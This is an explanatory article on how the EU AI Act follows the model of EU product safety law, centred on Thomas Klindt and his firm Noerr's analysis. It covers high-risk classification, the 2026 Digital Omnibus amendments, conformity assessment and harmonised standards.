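# Thomas Klindt and the EU AI Act as product safety legislation

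## Who Thomas Klindt is and what it means to call the AI Act a product safety law

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act bans a few uses of AI. Its heaviest requirements apply to AI systems that count as "high-risk" because of the product they belong to or the purpose they serve.

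Thomas Klindt is a German lawyer and law professor who has spent his career in EU product safety law, and his firm has published a short analysis that places the AI Act in that field. Lawyers who deal with machines, toys and lifts will find the Act's method familiar. A company checks its product against the legal requirements, declares that the product meets them, puts a CE mark on it and sells it throughout the EU. An inspector may check the product later. EU product safety law has worked in roughly this way for decades.

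### Klindt's work

Klindt is a partner in the Munich office of the law firm Noerr and professor of European product and technology law at the University of Bayreuth. According to Noerr's profile, he studied in Münster, has specialised in administrative law since 2003 and joined the firm in 2005. His administrative law background is relevant because product safety law is public law. It allows an authority to stop a manufacturer from selling a product, whereas product liability law deals with injured people's claims for money from the manufacturer.

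His main work is a commentary on the *Produktsicherheitsgesetz*, the German Product Safety Act. In German legal practice, a commentary explains a statute paragraph by paragraph. The third edition, *Produktsicherheitsgesetz ProdSG* (Klindt, 2021), runs to more than a thousand pages. Its index has entries for CE marking, software, embedded software and dual-use goods but none for artificial intelligence, as the European Commission first proposed the AI Act only that year. He has also written on product recalls and on Regulation (EC) No 765/2008, one of the legal foundations of the CE system. He co-edits the *Zeitschrift für Product Compliance* (ZfPC) and sits on the advisory board of InTeR, a journal for innovation and technology law.

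Klindt's view of the field is clearest in a signed article in PHi's *Jubiläumsausgabe 2022*, the anniversary issue of a journal on liability and insurance. In 1982, he recalls, German product safety law consisted mainly of a 1968 statute on technical work equipment, which chiefly protected workers. Except for medicines, authorities had in principle no power to stop a manufacturer's sales or order a recall. Since then the EU has passed harmonisation legislation for machinery, recreational craft, radio equipment and many other products, and authorities have gained both powers. Sometimes they can act on a purely formal fault, such as a wrong label or a defective declaration of conformity, even if the product endangers no one. In his experience, damages claims by injured users remain fairly rare, while the number of recalls has risen sharply. Anyone who comes to the AI Act from this practice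 will probably think about paperwork and inspections before court cases.

Klindt writes openly as a practitioner with clients. He argues in the same article that a manufacturer's civil-law duty normally ends with a clear warning to stop using the product, with exceptions such as pacemakers. In a well-known case about nursing beds, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had refused to find that one business owed another a duty to recall. In a footnote, Klindt discloses that he had given the legal advice on the fire risk in that case and would have faced a malpractice claim if the court had ruled differently.

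His record on AI is thin and mostly old. In discussing networked industry and autonomous systems, Wendt and Oberländer (2016) cite a 2015 article he wrote with a colleague, Bräutigam. In the Robotics Law Journal interview *Professor Dr Thomas Klindt, Noerr LLP* (2016), he described German business as mainly enthusiastic about robotics and AI, particularly the owner-managed firms that make up much of German industry. The journal headed the interview with his view that voluntary self-regulation by industry could bring legal certainty sooner. The interview came five years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so it would be a stretch to treat that view as a verdict on the Act. A limited search found no signed article, interview or recorded talk by Klindt on the AI Act itself.

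Klindt is due to chair Lexxion's *Responsible Defence AI* workshop in Vienna on 22 and 23 February 2027, give its opening keynote and host its closing session. The programme still lists September dates from an earlier schedule. The AI Act largely does not cover defence AI. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems whose purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security, but the Act still applies to a system sold for both military and civilian use.

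### How the New Legislative Framework works

Product lawyers recognise the AI Act's procedure from the New Legislative Framework (NLF). The NLF is a common template from 2008 for EU laws that lead to a CE mark, such as the law on toy safety.

The legislature first writes essential requirements, which describe a result and leave the technical solution open. A toy for children under three, for example, must not have parts that a child could swallow or inhale. European standards bodies then supply the detail at the Commission's request. The toy standard specifies a small cylinder, roughly the size of a toddler's throat, and any part that fits inside it is too small. Manufacturers don't have to follow the standard. If they do, and the EU has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that the toy meets the requirements the standard covers, a rule known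 as the presumption of conformity.

Next, the manufacturer carries out a conformity assessment. It examines the design, compiles technical documentation and, for some products, must bring in a notified body, an independent testing organisation authorised by a member state. The manufacturer then signs a declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it. The CE mark on the toy represents that declaration. No authority has approved the toy at this point, though many buyers assume one has. Once the toy carries the mark, a member state may not keep it off the market over a risk the law already covers, unless the state can show that something is wrong.

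Checks by the state come last. Market surveillance authorities take samples, ask for documents and can order a correction, withdrawal or recall. For medicines, by contrast, an authority must approve the product before anyone may sell it. The NLF is quicker and cheaper for industry, but it depends on standards that are good enough to test against and authorities with enough staff to check products.

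Three legal acts make up the framework, as KANBrief's *The new EU Product Safety Regulation* (2023) sets out:

- Regulation (EC) No 765/2008 governs accreditation, the system by which a national body confirms that testing organisations are competent. It also contains the general principles of the CE mark.
- Decision No 768/2008/EC is a set of model provisions: definitions, duties for each company in the supply chain, and a menu of assessment procedures. It imposes nothing on companies directly. While the EU was still debating it, the European Parliament (2007) explained its purpose as guidance for future legislation, so that later laws would be as consistent as politics and technology allowed.
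- Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 governs market surveillance. It replaced the corresponding part of Regulation 765/2008 in 2021 and gave authorities wider powers, including over online sales.

In *Revision of the New Legislative Framework (NLF)*, the German industry federation BDI calls the framework one of the EU's most successful regulatory systems, but adds that products have changed fundamentally since 2008 and that the framework needs targeted modernisation.

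The AI Act follows the sequence almost step for step. Articles 8 to 15 set the essential requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Article 40 gives systems that meet harmonised standards the presumption of conformity, Article 43 sets out the conformity assessment, and Articles 47 and 48 cover the declaration and the CE mark. Article 74 applies Regulation 2019/1020 to the checks afterwards. The drafters made the model explicit in recital 9, which places the Act's rules "in line with" the NLF.

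### Who answers for an AI system

Product law assigns duties by role in the supply chain, and most of the roles in the AI Act have a direct counterpart.

| Role in product law | Role in the AI Act | Main task under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Provider | Designs the system to meet the requirements, assesses it, signs the declaration |
| Authorised representative | Authorised representative | Acts inside the EU for a provider based elsewhere |
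| Importer | Importer | Confirms that a foreign provider has completed the assessment |
| Distributor | Distributor | Checks the CE mark and documents before passing the system on |
| Notified body | Notified body | Assesses the system where the law requires an outside assessor |
| Market surveillance authority | Market surveillance authority | Investigates and orders corrections after the sale |
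| Professional user, usually without duties | Deployer | Follows the instructions, assigns human oversight, monitors operation |

The provider in the AI Act corresponds to the manufacturer in product law, including in how other companies can become one. In product law, a company that sells another firm's goods under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, and someone who substantially alters a used product may have made a new one. Klindt's commentary indexes these ideas as "quasi-manufacturer" and "substantial modification". Article 25 of the AI Act applies both to high-risk AI. A company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies such a system so that it remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. So a firm that buys a general-purpose chatbot and uses it to rank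 job applicants can take on these duties, probably without having thought of itself as a manufacturer.

The deployer fits the product safety model less well. A carpenter who buys a saw has duties under workplace safety law but few under EU product law. A bank that uses a credit-scoring system has duties under the AI Act itself, because much of the harm depends on how staff use the output. German lawyers had seen something comparable in the Product Safety Act on which Klindt comments, which used to regulate the operation as well as the sale of steam boilers, pressure vessels and similar installations. Those operating rules came from German law, though, and the NLF has no equivalent.

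### Noerr's thesis

Klindt's firm, Noerr, published the client note *Artificial intelligence under control* (2024) on 12 July 2024, the day the Act appeared in the Official Journal. The note names no author, so its views can be attributed only to the firm. Noerr classifies the Act as a European harmonisation regulation for product compliance that "follows the formula of the New Legislative Framework". But it adds that the requirements for high-risk systems "go far beyond ensuring product safety", and mentions cybersecurity, data protection, documentation and transparency in particular.

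The first half of this thesis is not controversial among product lawyers. Benedikt Rohrßen (2024) calls the AI Act "the product safety law for artificial intelligence" in the title of *KI & CE*, an article for ZfPC, the journal that Klindt co-edits. The articles of the Act support this classification.

The second half is also right, but Noerr's examples are not the best ones. Documentation requirements are as old as the CE mark, and cybersecurity was already moving into product law. In 2022 Klindt treated how far product safety rules could cover cybersecurity as an open question, and the EU answered in 2024 with the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes security a condition of the CE mark for most products with digital elements. The bigger departure is that the AI Act aims at a high level of protection for fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law, as well as for health and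 safety (Article 1, reprinted with the matching recitals in Universität Potsdam's *Die Bestimmungen der KI-VO (EU) 2024/1689*, 2025). Recruitment software that ranks women below equally qualified men causes no physical injury, and a physical test like the small cylinder used to check for choking hazards cannot detect the harm.

CE marking already covers more than safety. Some NLF laws limit electromagnetic interference or hazardous substances in electronics, and the procedure works well enough for these because a laboratory can measure them. Whether an AI system treats people fairly, however, depends partly on who uses it, on whom, and on what a court would call discrimination. The NLF procedure can protect any public interest that someone can turn into a testable requirement. The central dispute about the product safety reading is whether fundamental rights can be turned into such requirements,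 and Noerr's note does not address it.

### Was software new to product law?

Noerr also claims that the AI Act brought "software as such" under harmonised EU product regulation for the first time. The claim has a solid background in German law. Klindt wrote in PHi that, as a general rule, product safety law does not treat software on its own as a product, because it lacks the physical substance a product must have. Software built into a device does count, because it is physically part of the device.

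The same question had divided lawyers in product liability, where the old directive of 1985 referred only to "movables". For some, the answer depended on the data carrier. Joggerst and Wendt (2021), in *Die Weiterentwicklung der Produkthaftungsrichtlinie*, pointed out that a program sold on a disc would then fall under the directive, while the identical program offered as a download would not. They thought the distinction untenable and favoured a simple clarification that software is covered. Klindt took the stricter view that the law as it stood in 2022 did not cover software as such, whatever a reformed directive might do.

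Noerr's claim is wrong, however, as a statement about all of EU product law. Stand-alone software has been able to qualify as a medical device since 2010, and the Medical Devices Regulation (EU) 2017/745 names software in its definition. In 2017 the EU Court of Justice confirmed that this included a program that checked prescriptions against patient data for dangerous interactions and doses, although the program did not act directly on the patient's body. Such software needs a CE mark. Under the Machinery Regulation, adopted a year before the AI Act, software sold separately can also be a safety component. None of this contradicts Klindt, whose rule concerned the German Product Safety Act, which does not apply to medical devices.

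"Software as such" also describes the AI Act's scope too broadly. An ordinary spreadsheet or payroll program that only follows rules written by people is not an AI system under the Act. The Cyber Resilience Act, which followed a few months later, comes much closer to regulating software in general. Noerr could fairly have written that the AI Act was the first harmonisation law to cover one kind of software across all sectors, whatever device it runs on. That was a smaller change for makers of diagnostic software than the note suggests, but companies selling recruitment software had never needed a CE mark before.

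## How an AI system comes to be classed as high-risk

Diagnostic software and recruitment software can both be high-risk AI systems, but under different parts of Article 6. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Tristan Marcelin calls this "the product safety route" in *AI Act* (2025), his European Parliament briefing on the timetable. Article 6(2) covers AI whose use is listed in Annex III, even if no product law has ever applied to it.

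### The product route

Article 6(1) has two conditions, and both must hold:

- The AI system is a safety component of a product that one of the laws in Annex I covers, or is itself such a product.
- That product has to undergo third-party conformity assessment, meaning that an outside body examines it.

Annex I lists EU laws rather than individual products. The laws cover machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things.

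A component counts as a "safety component" if it has a safety function or if its failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which went out for consultation in May, illustrate the difference with household gas appliances. An AI system that tunes the combustion to save energy has no safety function, but it is still a safety component if a fault in it could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion. An AI system that only learns the household's habits and adjusts the heating schedule isn't one, because its failure would lead to discomfort or a higher bill.

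The provider has a good deal of control over the first of these tests because it decides what the system is for, as shown by its instructions, technical documentation and advertising. It can't avoid the failure test by changing these documents, because that test depends on the product's design and on what happens when the AI gives a wrong answer, responds late or stops working. In the Commission's view, the danger has to be real in that product, not just theoretical. Harm to health includes psychological trauma, but purely financial loss doesn't count. A system that times a lift's doors can meet the failure test even if its maker only wanted a more efficient lift. A music recommender in a toy meets neither test, nor do most AI functions in fridges, washing machines and televisions.

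The condition about third-party assessment bases the AI Act's idea of risk on earlier decisions, in each product law, about which products are hazardous or complex enough to need an outside examiner. A gas boiler always needs one, but many other products don't, and AI inside them stays outside Article 6(1). Because the Act's drafters did not rank products by danger themselves, manufacturers avoid a second risk classification that might contradict the first. However, the EU drew many of these categories with mechanical, electrical or chemical hazards in mind, so they may leave out a simple product that becomes dangerous only because of its AI.

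Manufacturers of some toys and machines can either bring in a notified body or, if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, assess the product themselves. It isn't obvious that the law "requires" a third-party assessment in these cases. The European Commission argues that it does for the purpose of classification, because manufacturers could otherwise choose their own risk class by choosing an assessment procedure. Recital 15 of the new Toy Safety Regulation supports the same interpretation for toys.

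Read literally, Article 6(1) could be taken to mean that manufacturers are not required to undergo a third-party assessment they may lawfully avoid. But the 2026 amendment supports the Commission's reading. The new Article 43(3) lets manufacturers of products with high-risk AI keep the self-assessment option, which would make little sense if having that option took the product out of the high-risk class. The European Commission notes in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. According to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

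### The uses in Annex III

Classification under Annex III does not depend on any product law. The law firm William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* lists the annex's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and borders, and courts and democratic processes. Within each area, the annex covers only specific uses. Under employment, for example, it covers recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, the allocation of tasks based on personal traits, and performance monitoring, but not ordinary payroll work.

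Most of these uses had no earlier risk classification for the legislature to borrow. No notified body had ever examined a program that ranks job applicants, for example, so the legislature had to judge for itself which decisions can seriously damage someone's life. Most of the entries concern fundamental rights. The main exception is critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in systems such as road traffic and water supply.

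A use on the list is only a starting point. Under Article 6(3), a system in one of these areas is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It has to fit at least one of four cases:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting job applications by reference number.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter.
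- It looks for patterns or deviations in earlier human decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh marks, and doesn't replace those decisions without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

None of this exempts a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as performance or reliability. Such a system is always high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III. Software that scores and ranks applicants will therefore rarely avoid being classed as high-risk.

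The provider makes this judgement itself. It must document its reasoning before sale, show it to an authority on request and register the system in a public EU database. Since the 2026 amendment, providers no longer have to include a summary of their reasons in the entry or name the member states where they sell the system, but the public will still see which exception they rely on. Self-classification is familiar to product lawyers, because manufacturers of ordinary products also classify their own goods. It is more unusual to have to register a product because its provider considers it not to be high-risk.

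### Sections A and B of Annex I

The consequences of being classed as high-risk through the product route differ greatly depending on which section of Annex I lists the product's law. In the 2024 text, Section A listed twelve laws, all based on the New Legislative Framework (NLF). For products under these laws, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, alongside the sector's own.

Section B originally contained laws outside the NLF, on cars, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, among others. In these sectors an authority or a specialised body typically has to approve a design before anyone may sell it, and the legislature did not want to add a second procedure. AI in these products can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but that classification has very little direct effect. Articles 102 to 109 require the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes further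 technical rules for each sector. The Commission's draft names lane assistance in cars as a possible safety component. Even if it is high-risk, its developer has to follow the vehicle rules, and Articles 8 to 15 apply only once those rules incorporate them.

The placement of a law therefore became a political issue. Moving it from Section A to Section B keeps the AI systems it covers classed as high-risk but removes most of the resulting duties, at least until the sector's own rules impose comparable ones.

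### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026. Recital 7 gives the reason for revising the definition of a safety component: the old wording was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. The new Article 3(14) keeps both tests. It adds that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Three new paragraphs in Article 6, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with the rest of the adopted text, go further:

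- Under Article 6(1a), AI is not a safety component if its sole use is for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.
- Under Article 6(1b), it is one after all if its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Under Article 6(1c), a third-party assessment doesn't count if the product needs it solely because of other risks, such as radio interference.

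For most products the new definition probably changes little, since the Commission had already interpreted the old one in nearly the same way in its draft. However, Article 3(14) covers property as well as people, while Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". An AI heating scheduler, for example, might fail during a frost and cause the pipes to burst in an empty house. Article 3(14) on its own would make the scheduler a safety component, but Article 6(1a) seems to exclude it as a convenience function, and Article 6(1b), read literally, doesn't bring it back in. A court might treat the omission of property as deliberate or as loose drafting.

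Article 6(1c) matters more, particularly for connected devices. EU radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess the safety of their devices themselves. When they do need a notified body, it is usually for reasons other than safety, such as the use of radio spectrum or the protection of personal data. Most connected devices will therefore probably fall outside the product route unless another law, such as the one on toys, also covers them. The Commission's draft included fundamental rights here, along with health and safety, but Article 6(1c) leaves fundamental rights out. A device that needs an outside assessment only for privacy reasons therefore no longer qualifies. This limits the product route more strictly to safety and makes the protection of fundamental rights depend even more on Annex III.

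The amendment also deals with duplication inside Section A. Under the new Article 2(13), the Commission can limit how far Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 apply to high-risk products where a Section A law already gives equal or better protection. The limit must not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission has to specify the systems and requirements by 2 August 2027 in delegated acts, which are detailed rules that Parliament or the Council can veto. Until then, manufacturers don't know which duties will no longer apply.

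### The new dates

Noerr's client note of July 2024 describes the Act as first published, so its transition periods for high-risk systems are out of date. The new dates for the main rules are these:

| High-risk systems | Date in the 2024 Act | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment took effect six days before the Annex III rules would have started to apply. The reasons given in Recital 40 are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

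Article 111(2) exempts high-risk systems already on the market before these dates unless their design changes significantly. According to recital 39, the exemption applies to the type and model. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a recruitment system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. This gives companies a reason to launch early. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed.

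### The dispute over moving whole sectors

During the negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to move product laws from Section A to Section B, a step known in Germany as the "Sektor-Exit". Industry had complained of double regulation. A company that makes infusion pumps already has to manage risks, run a quality system, keep a technical file and answer to a notified body under medical device law. The AI Act requires all of these again, specifically for AI. If the second set of paperwork only repeats the first, it costs money without making the pumps safer. The adopted law is a little inconsistent on whether this happens. The legislature describes the AI Act in recital 37 as complementing the sector laws without duplicating them, but accepts in recital 42 that the Act and the Machinery Regulation "might lead to overlaps".

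The most detailed reply, TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* (March 2026), examined each of the twelve product areas in Section A. It checked whether each law mentioned AI, self-evolving systems, autonomous systems or anything comparable, and judged how far the law dealt with risks specific to AI. It found no AI-specific requirements in 11 of the 12 areas, and rules on a few aspects in the other, machinery. It concluded that a sector exit would amount to deregulation, with a gap of five to ten years before new sector rules could apply.

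TÜV AI.Lab is a joint venture that five German testing companies founded in 2023: TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV NORD, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen. Such companies earn money from conformity assessment, so they have an interest in keeping AI requirements that involve testing. Industry has the opposite interest. Anyone can check the count against the laws.

The inference from the count is weaker. NLF laws prescribe results, so a lift law that never mentions AI still requires that an AI-controlled door not crush anyone. TÜV AI.Lab itself accepts that medical device law has general rules on software design, risk management and performance, and its analysis did not cover technical standards or official guidance, which contain much of the detail in product law. "Complete deregulation" is therefore too strong. But TÜV AI.Lab is right that the sector laws offer little on how to check training data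 or how a person should supervise the system, and a general duty to make a safe product doesn't tell a manufacturer how to do either. This suggests that the Commission will have most room to use Article 2(13) for general duties such as quality management, and least for requirements specific to AI.

In the end the legislature moved only machinery to Section B, the one area where TÜV AI.Lab had found any AI rules. The Commission must ensure by a fixed date that the AI Act's requirements "are reflected" for machinery, a firmer duty than in older Section B sectors such as aircraft, where it must take them "into account". According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the European consumer organisation BEUC thought the political deal of May 2026 weakened key protections, while the technology associations CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE wanted deeper simplification.

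### A camera that stops a robot

Suppose a company sells a camera system to firms that build robot cells, the enclosed areas where industrial robots work. The system uses an AI model to recognise when a person comes near, and then stops the robot. The Commission's draft uses almost the same case as an example of a safety component.

Under the 2024 text, the camera met the first condition because its purpose is to prevent injury. The second condition depends on the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and has its own list of products that need special scrutiny. If the camera's model keeps learning in use, the company must use a notified body. If the model is fixed at the time of sale, the camera is still on the list as a device for detecting people, but the company may assess it itself under suitable harmonised standards. On the Commission's reading, the camera is high-risk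 in both cases.

The result may differ if a robot manufacturer builds the same fixed-model camera into its own robot and never sells it separately. The product is then the robot, and ordinary industrial robots aren't on the machinery list, so the second condition probably isn't met, even though the camera does the same job and a worker it missed would be hurt just as badly.

From August 2027, the AI Act's requirements would have applied directly to the camera sold separately. The company would have had to show, for instance, that its training images were representative of the people who enter such cells, including workers who kneel or wear reflective clothing.

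The amendment leaves the classification unchanged, since safety is still both the camera's purpose and the reason for the outside assessment. The source of the requirements changes, because machinery is now in Section B. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French body concerned with occupational risks, describes the Machinery Regulation as the primary framework for AI with a safety function in a machine. The Commission must add requirements to that regulation that reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, as well as the Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, the company can rely on those written for the AI Act.

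Before then, the camera has to meet the Machinery Regulation as it stands. The regulation's AI rules require a machine with self-evolving behaviour to stay within defined limits, record safety-related decisions and allow correction. As TÜV AI.Lab points out, these rules don't apply to a model that has finished learning, so a camera with such a model has to meet only the general machinery rules.

Under the 2024 text, the factory that uses the robot cell would have been a deployer, with duties to assign human oversight and monitor the system. The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over into machinery law doesn't include those duties. Workplace safety law still applies, but the AI Act no longer imposes deployer duties on the factory for this camera.

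If the same camera only inspects finished welds, it is not a safety component under either version, unless a wrong reading could set the robot moving while someone is inside the cell. Ahmadi and Haas, of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advise machine makers to classify such borderline functions early, because the classification affects market access and liability.

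## From legal requirements to the CE mark: assessment and standards

The provider of a high-risk system must complete a fixed series of steps before sale, in the same order as under the New Legislative Framework (NLF).

### The provider's steps before sale

The provider first has to build the system so that it meets seven articles of the AI Act:

- **Article 9:** identify the foreseeable risks, test the system and reduce the risks to an acceptable level.
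- **Article 10:** use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible.
- **Article 11:** write technical documentation and keep it up to date.
- **Article 12:** make the system log events automatically.
- **Article 13:** give deployers instructions that explain the system's purpose, accuracy and limits.
- **Article 14:** design the system so that a person can oversee it.
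- **Article 15:** achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Kaminski and Selbst point out in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* that some of these articles require a result, while others mainly require a record for an authority to examine later. The required results are often vague, and the Act gives no figure for an "acceptable" risk or an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

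Article 17 requires the company itself to have a quality management system, meaning written procedures and clear responsibilities for tasks such as design, testing and data handling. Its thirteen elements include a strategy for complying with the law and a procedure for reporting serious incidents.

The technical file describes how the system works, how the provider trained and tested it, and which standards the provider followed. Small companies can use a shorter form. The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market, because an authority may ask for it long after the sale.

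The next step is the conformity assessment, which *Conformity Assessments under the EU AI Act* (Serban, Rovilos and Demetzou, 2025) describes as an overarching accountability tool for high-risk systems. If the system passes, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity under Article 47 and affixes the CE mark under Article 48. A system supplied digitally can carry a digital mark if users can easily find it in the interface or through a machine-readable code.

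Providers of most Annex III systems must also register them in the EU database. Entries for policing and migration systems go into a section closed to the public, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. A system that is high-risk only through the product route does not need to be registered.

### Three assessment routes

Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment. For most Annex III uses, such as recruitment, education and credit scoring, the provider does it alone, under a procedure called internal control, and no outsider reviews the work before sale. The provider checks its quality management against Article 17 and its technical file against the requirements for the system. It also confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring after sale match the file. Providers of AI that controls a water supply also assess their own systems, which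 Kaminski and Selbst find in some ways even more surprising than self-assessment where fundamental rights are at stake.

Biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer their emotions, follow a stricter rule. Under the 2024 wording, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024), a provider that has applied harmonised standards can choose between internal control and a notified body. Without such standards, or if it has applied them only in part, the provider must use a notified body. The Commission can adopt common specifications, which substitute for missing standards and have the same effect.

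The notified body audits the provider's quality management and examines the technical file. It can demand further tests or run its own, and it later checks whether the provider still follows its procedures. If the system is for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

For products under Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the procedure that the sector's law already prescribes, and the AI requirements become part of it. This avoids assessing one product twice, but the thoroughness of the AI check then depends on a procedure that the legislature usually designed without AI in mind.

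### When a changed system needs a new assessment

A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment, even if the same deployer continues to use the system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's purpose.

Without a special rule, a system that keeps learning might need a new assessment every time it learned something. Article 43(4) lets the provider define future changes in advance. If the technical file describes them and the first assessment covered them, they don't count as substantial. For example, a provider of recruitment software might plan a monthly update and set limits on how far accuracy may fall or how much results may differ between men and women. An update within those limits needs no new assessment, but the provider would need one to sell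 the same software for choosing whom to dismiss.

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, doubt that a single inspection can establish much about a system that learns or whose workings are opaque. The system's performance may decline in use, or its past decisions may feed back into its data and make it more biased. They think an assessor must also examine how the company handles such changes, and must keep checking. A notified body does this for biometric systems, but internal control includes no comparable outside surveillance. The recruitment provider in the example would itself write the limits, measure the software against them and decide whether it had stayed within them.

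Jacobs and colleagues work for Germany's national accreditation body, though they write in their own name. Their employer's field would probably grow if more systems needed outside assessment. But their point about learning systems doesn't depend on that interest, and it applies to any product that changes after it has been assessed.

### One file for diagnostic imaging software

Software that marks possible lung tumours on CT scans is high-risk through the product route, because the Medical Devices Regulation generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs diagnostic decisions.

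The company can add the elements of Article 17 to its existing quality management system for medical devices instead of building a second one. Under Article 11(2), one technical file must cover both laws, so the company adds its AI documentation to the clinical evidence, software tests and risk analysis that medical device law already requires.

The company's notified body then examines everything in one procedure. A national authority has to confirm that the body has enough in-house knowledge of AI to do this. The company then signs one declaration that names both regulations, and the software carries one CE mark, followed by the notified body's number, to indicate compliance with both.

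The company still has to meet both sets of requirements. Medical device law requires the software to perform safely and do what its maker promises. The AI Act also requires the company to examine where the training scans came from and whether they represent the patients and scanners the software will be used with. If most of the scans came from one make of scanner, the company has to find out how well the software works with others. Under Article 14 it must also design for the danger that radiologists trust the software too readily and stop looking for tumours it hasn't marked. If the company counts as a controller of patients' data, it may also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which the conformity assessment doesn't replace.

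Medical device law suits AI fairly well because the notified body normally examines both the company's quality management and the product's documentation, and returns for regular audits. Other sector laws suit it less consistently. In one common procedure, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then promises that the rest of its production will match. This works for a gas valve but less well for AI, because nobody has to audit the organisation that will maintain and update the system.

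In its Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted to add a quality management assessment for all Section A products and drop the AI Act's own rules on how a notified body examines their technical files. Jacobs and colleagues objected that nobody would then have to test the AI system itself where a sector procedure covers only quality assurance. They think an assessor needs to do both. The notified body for the imaging software already does, which shows that this is feasible.

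They also found a gap in the medical device rules. Most custom-made devices, which a manufacturer designs for one patient, don't need a notified body even if they pose a high risk. Any AI in them therefore falls outside the product route, and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply to it.

### What a harmonised standard proves

Harmonised standards fill in the Act's vague requirements, and the presumption of conformity under Article 40 shifts the burden of proof. For instance, a provider that follows a logging standard listed in the Official Journal need not prove separately that its logs are good enough, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. Kaminski and Selbst call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer standards within. They expect the standards to become the main way companies comply.

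The presumption of conformity covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so following a standard on logging does not establish that the training data complies. An authority can rebut the presumption, including by showing that the standard itself is deficient. The presumption also applies only to the AI Act, so recruitment software that follows every relevant standard can still break discrimination law.

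The first AI standard gained this status on 14 October 2026, when the Commission listed EN 18286:2026, on quality management, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard applies to AI providers in any sector and is part of a broader suite.

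Many companies already hold certificates for ISO 9001, on general quality management, or ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act Webinar* (2026) compares both with Article 17 of the Act. Neither standard has a counterpart to the Act's duties on compliance strategy, serious incident reports or communication with authorities. BSI, the British standards body, sells standards and training, so it benefits from pointing out these gaps, but anyone with the three texts can check the comparison.

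The legal effect of EN 18286 is slightly unclear. The 2024 wording of Article 40 attached the presumption of conformity to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 and to certain duties for general-purpose models, but not to quality management, which is in Article 17. IBF Solutions, which sells software for CE marking, still takes the presumption to cover quality management. Authorities will probably agree, since listing the standard would otherwise have very little effect.

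The larger gap is in the requirements for the AI system itself. The Commission's request to the standards bodies, first issued in 2023, also covers risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. As of 11 November 2026, IBF Solutions reported no listed standard other than EN 18286. Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15 therefore seem to lack one. Article 11, on the technical file, needs one least because Annex IV already lists the file's contents. A company can now show that it has a sound procedure for testing accuracy, but no listed standard specifies how accurate the system has to be.

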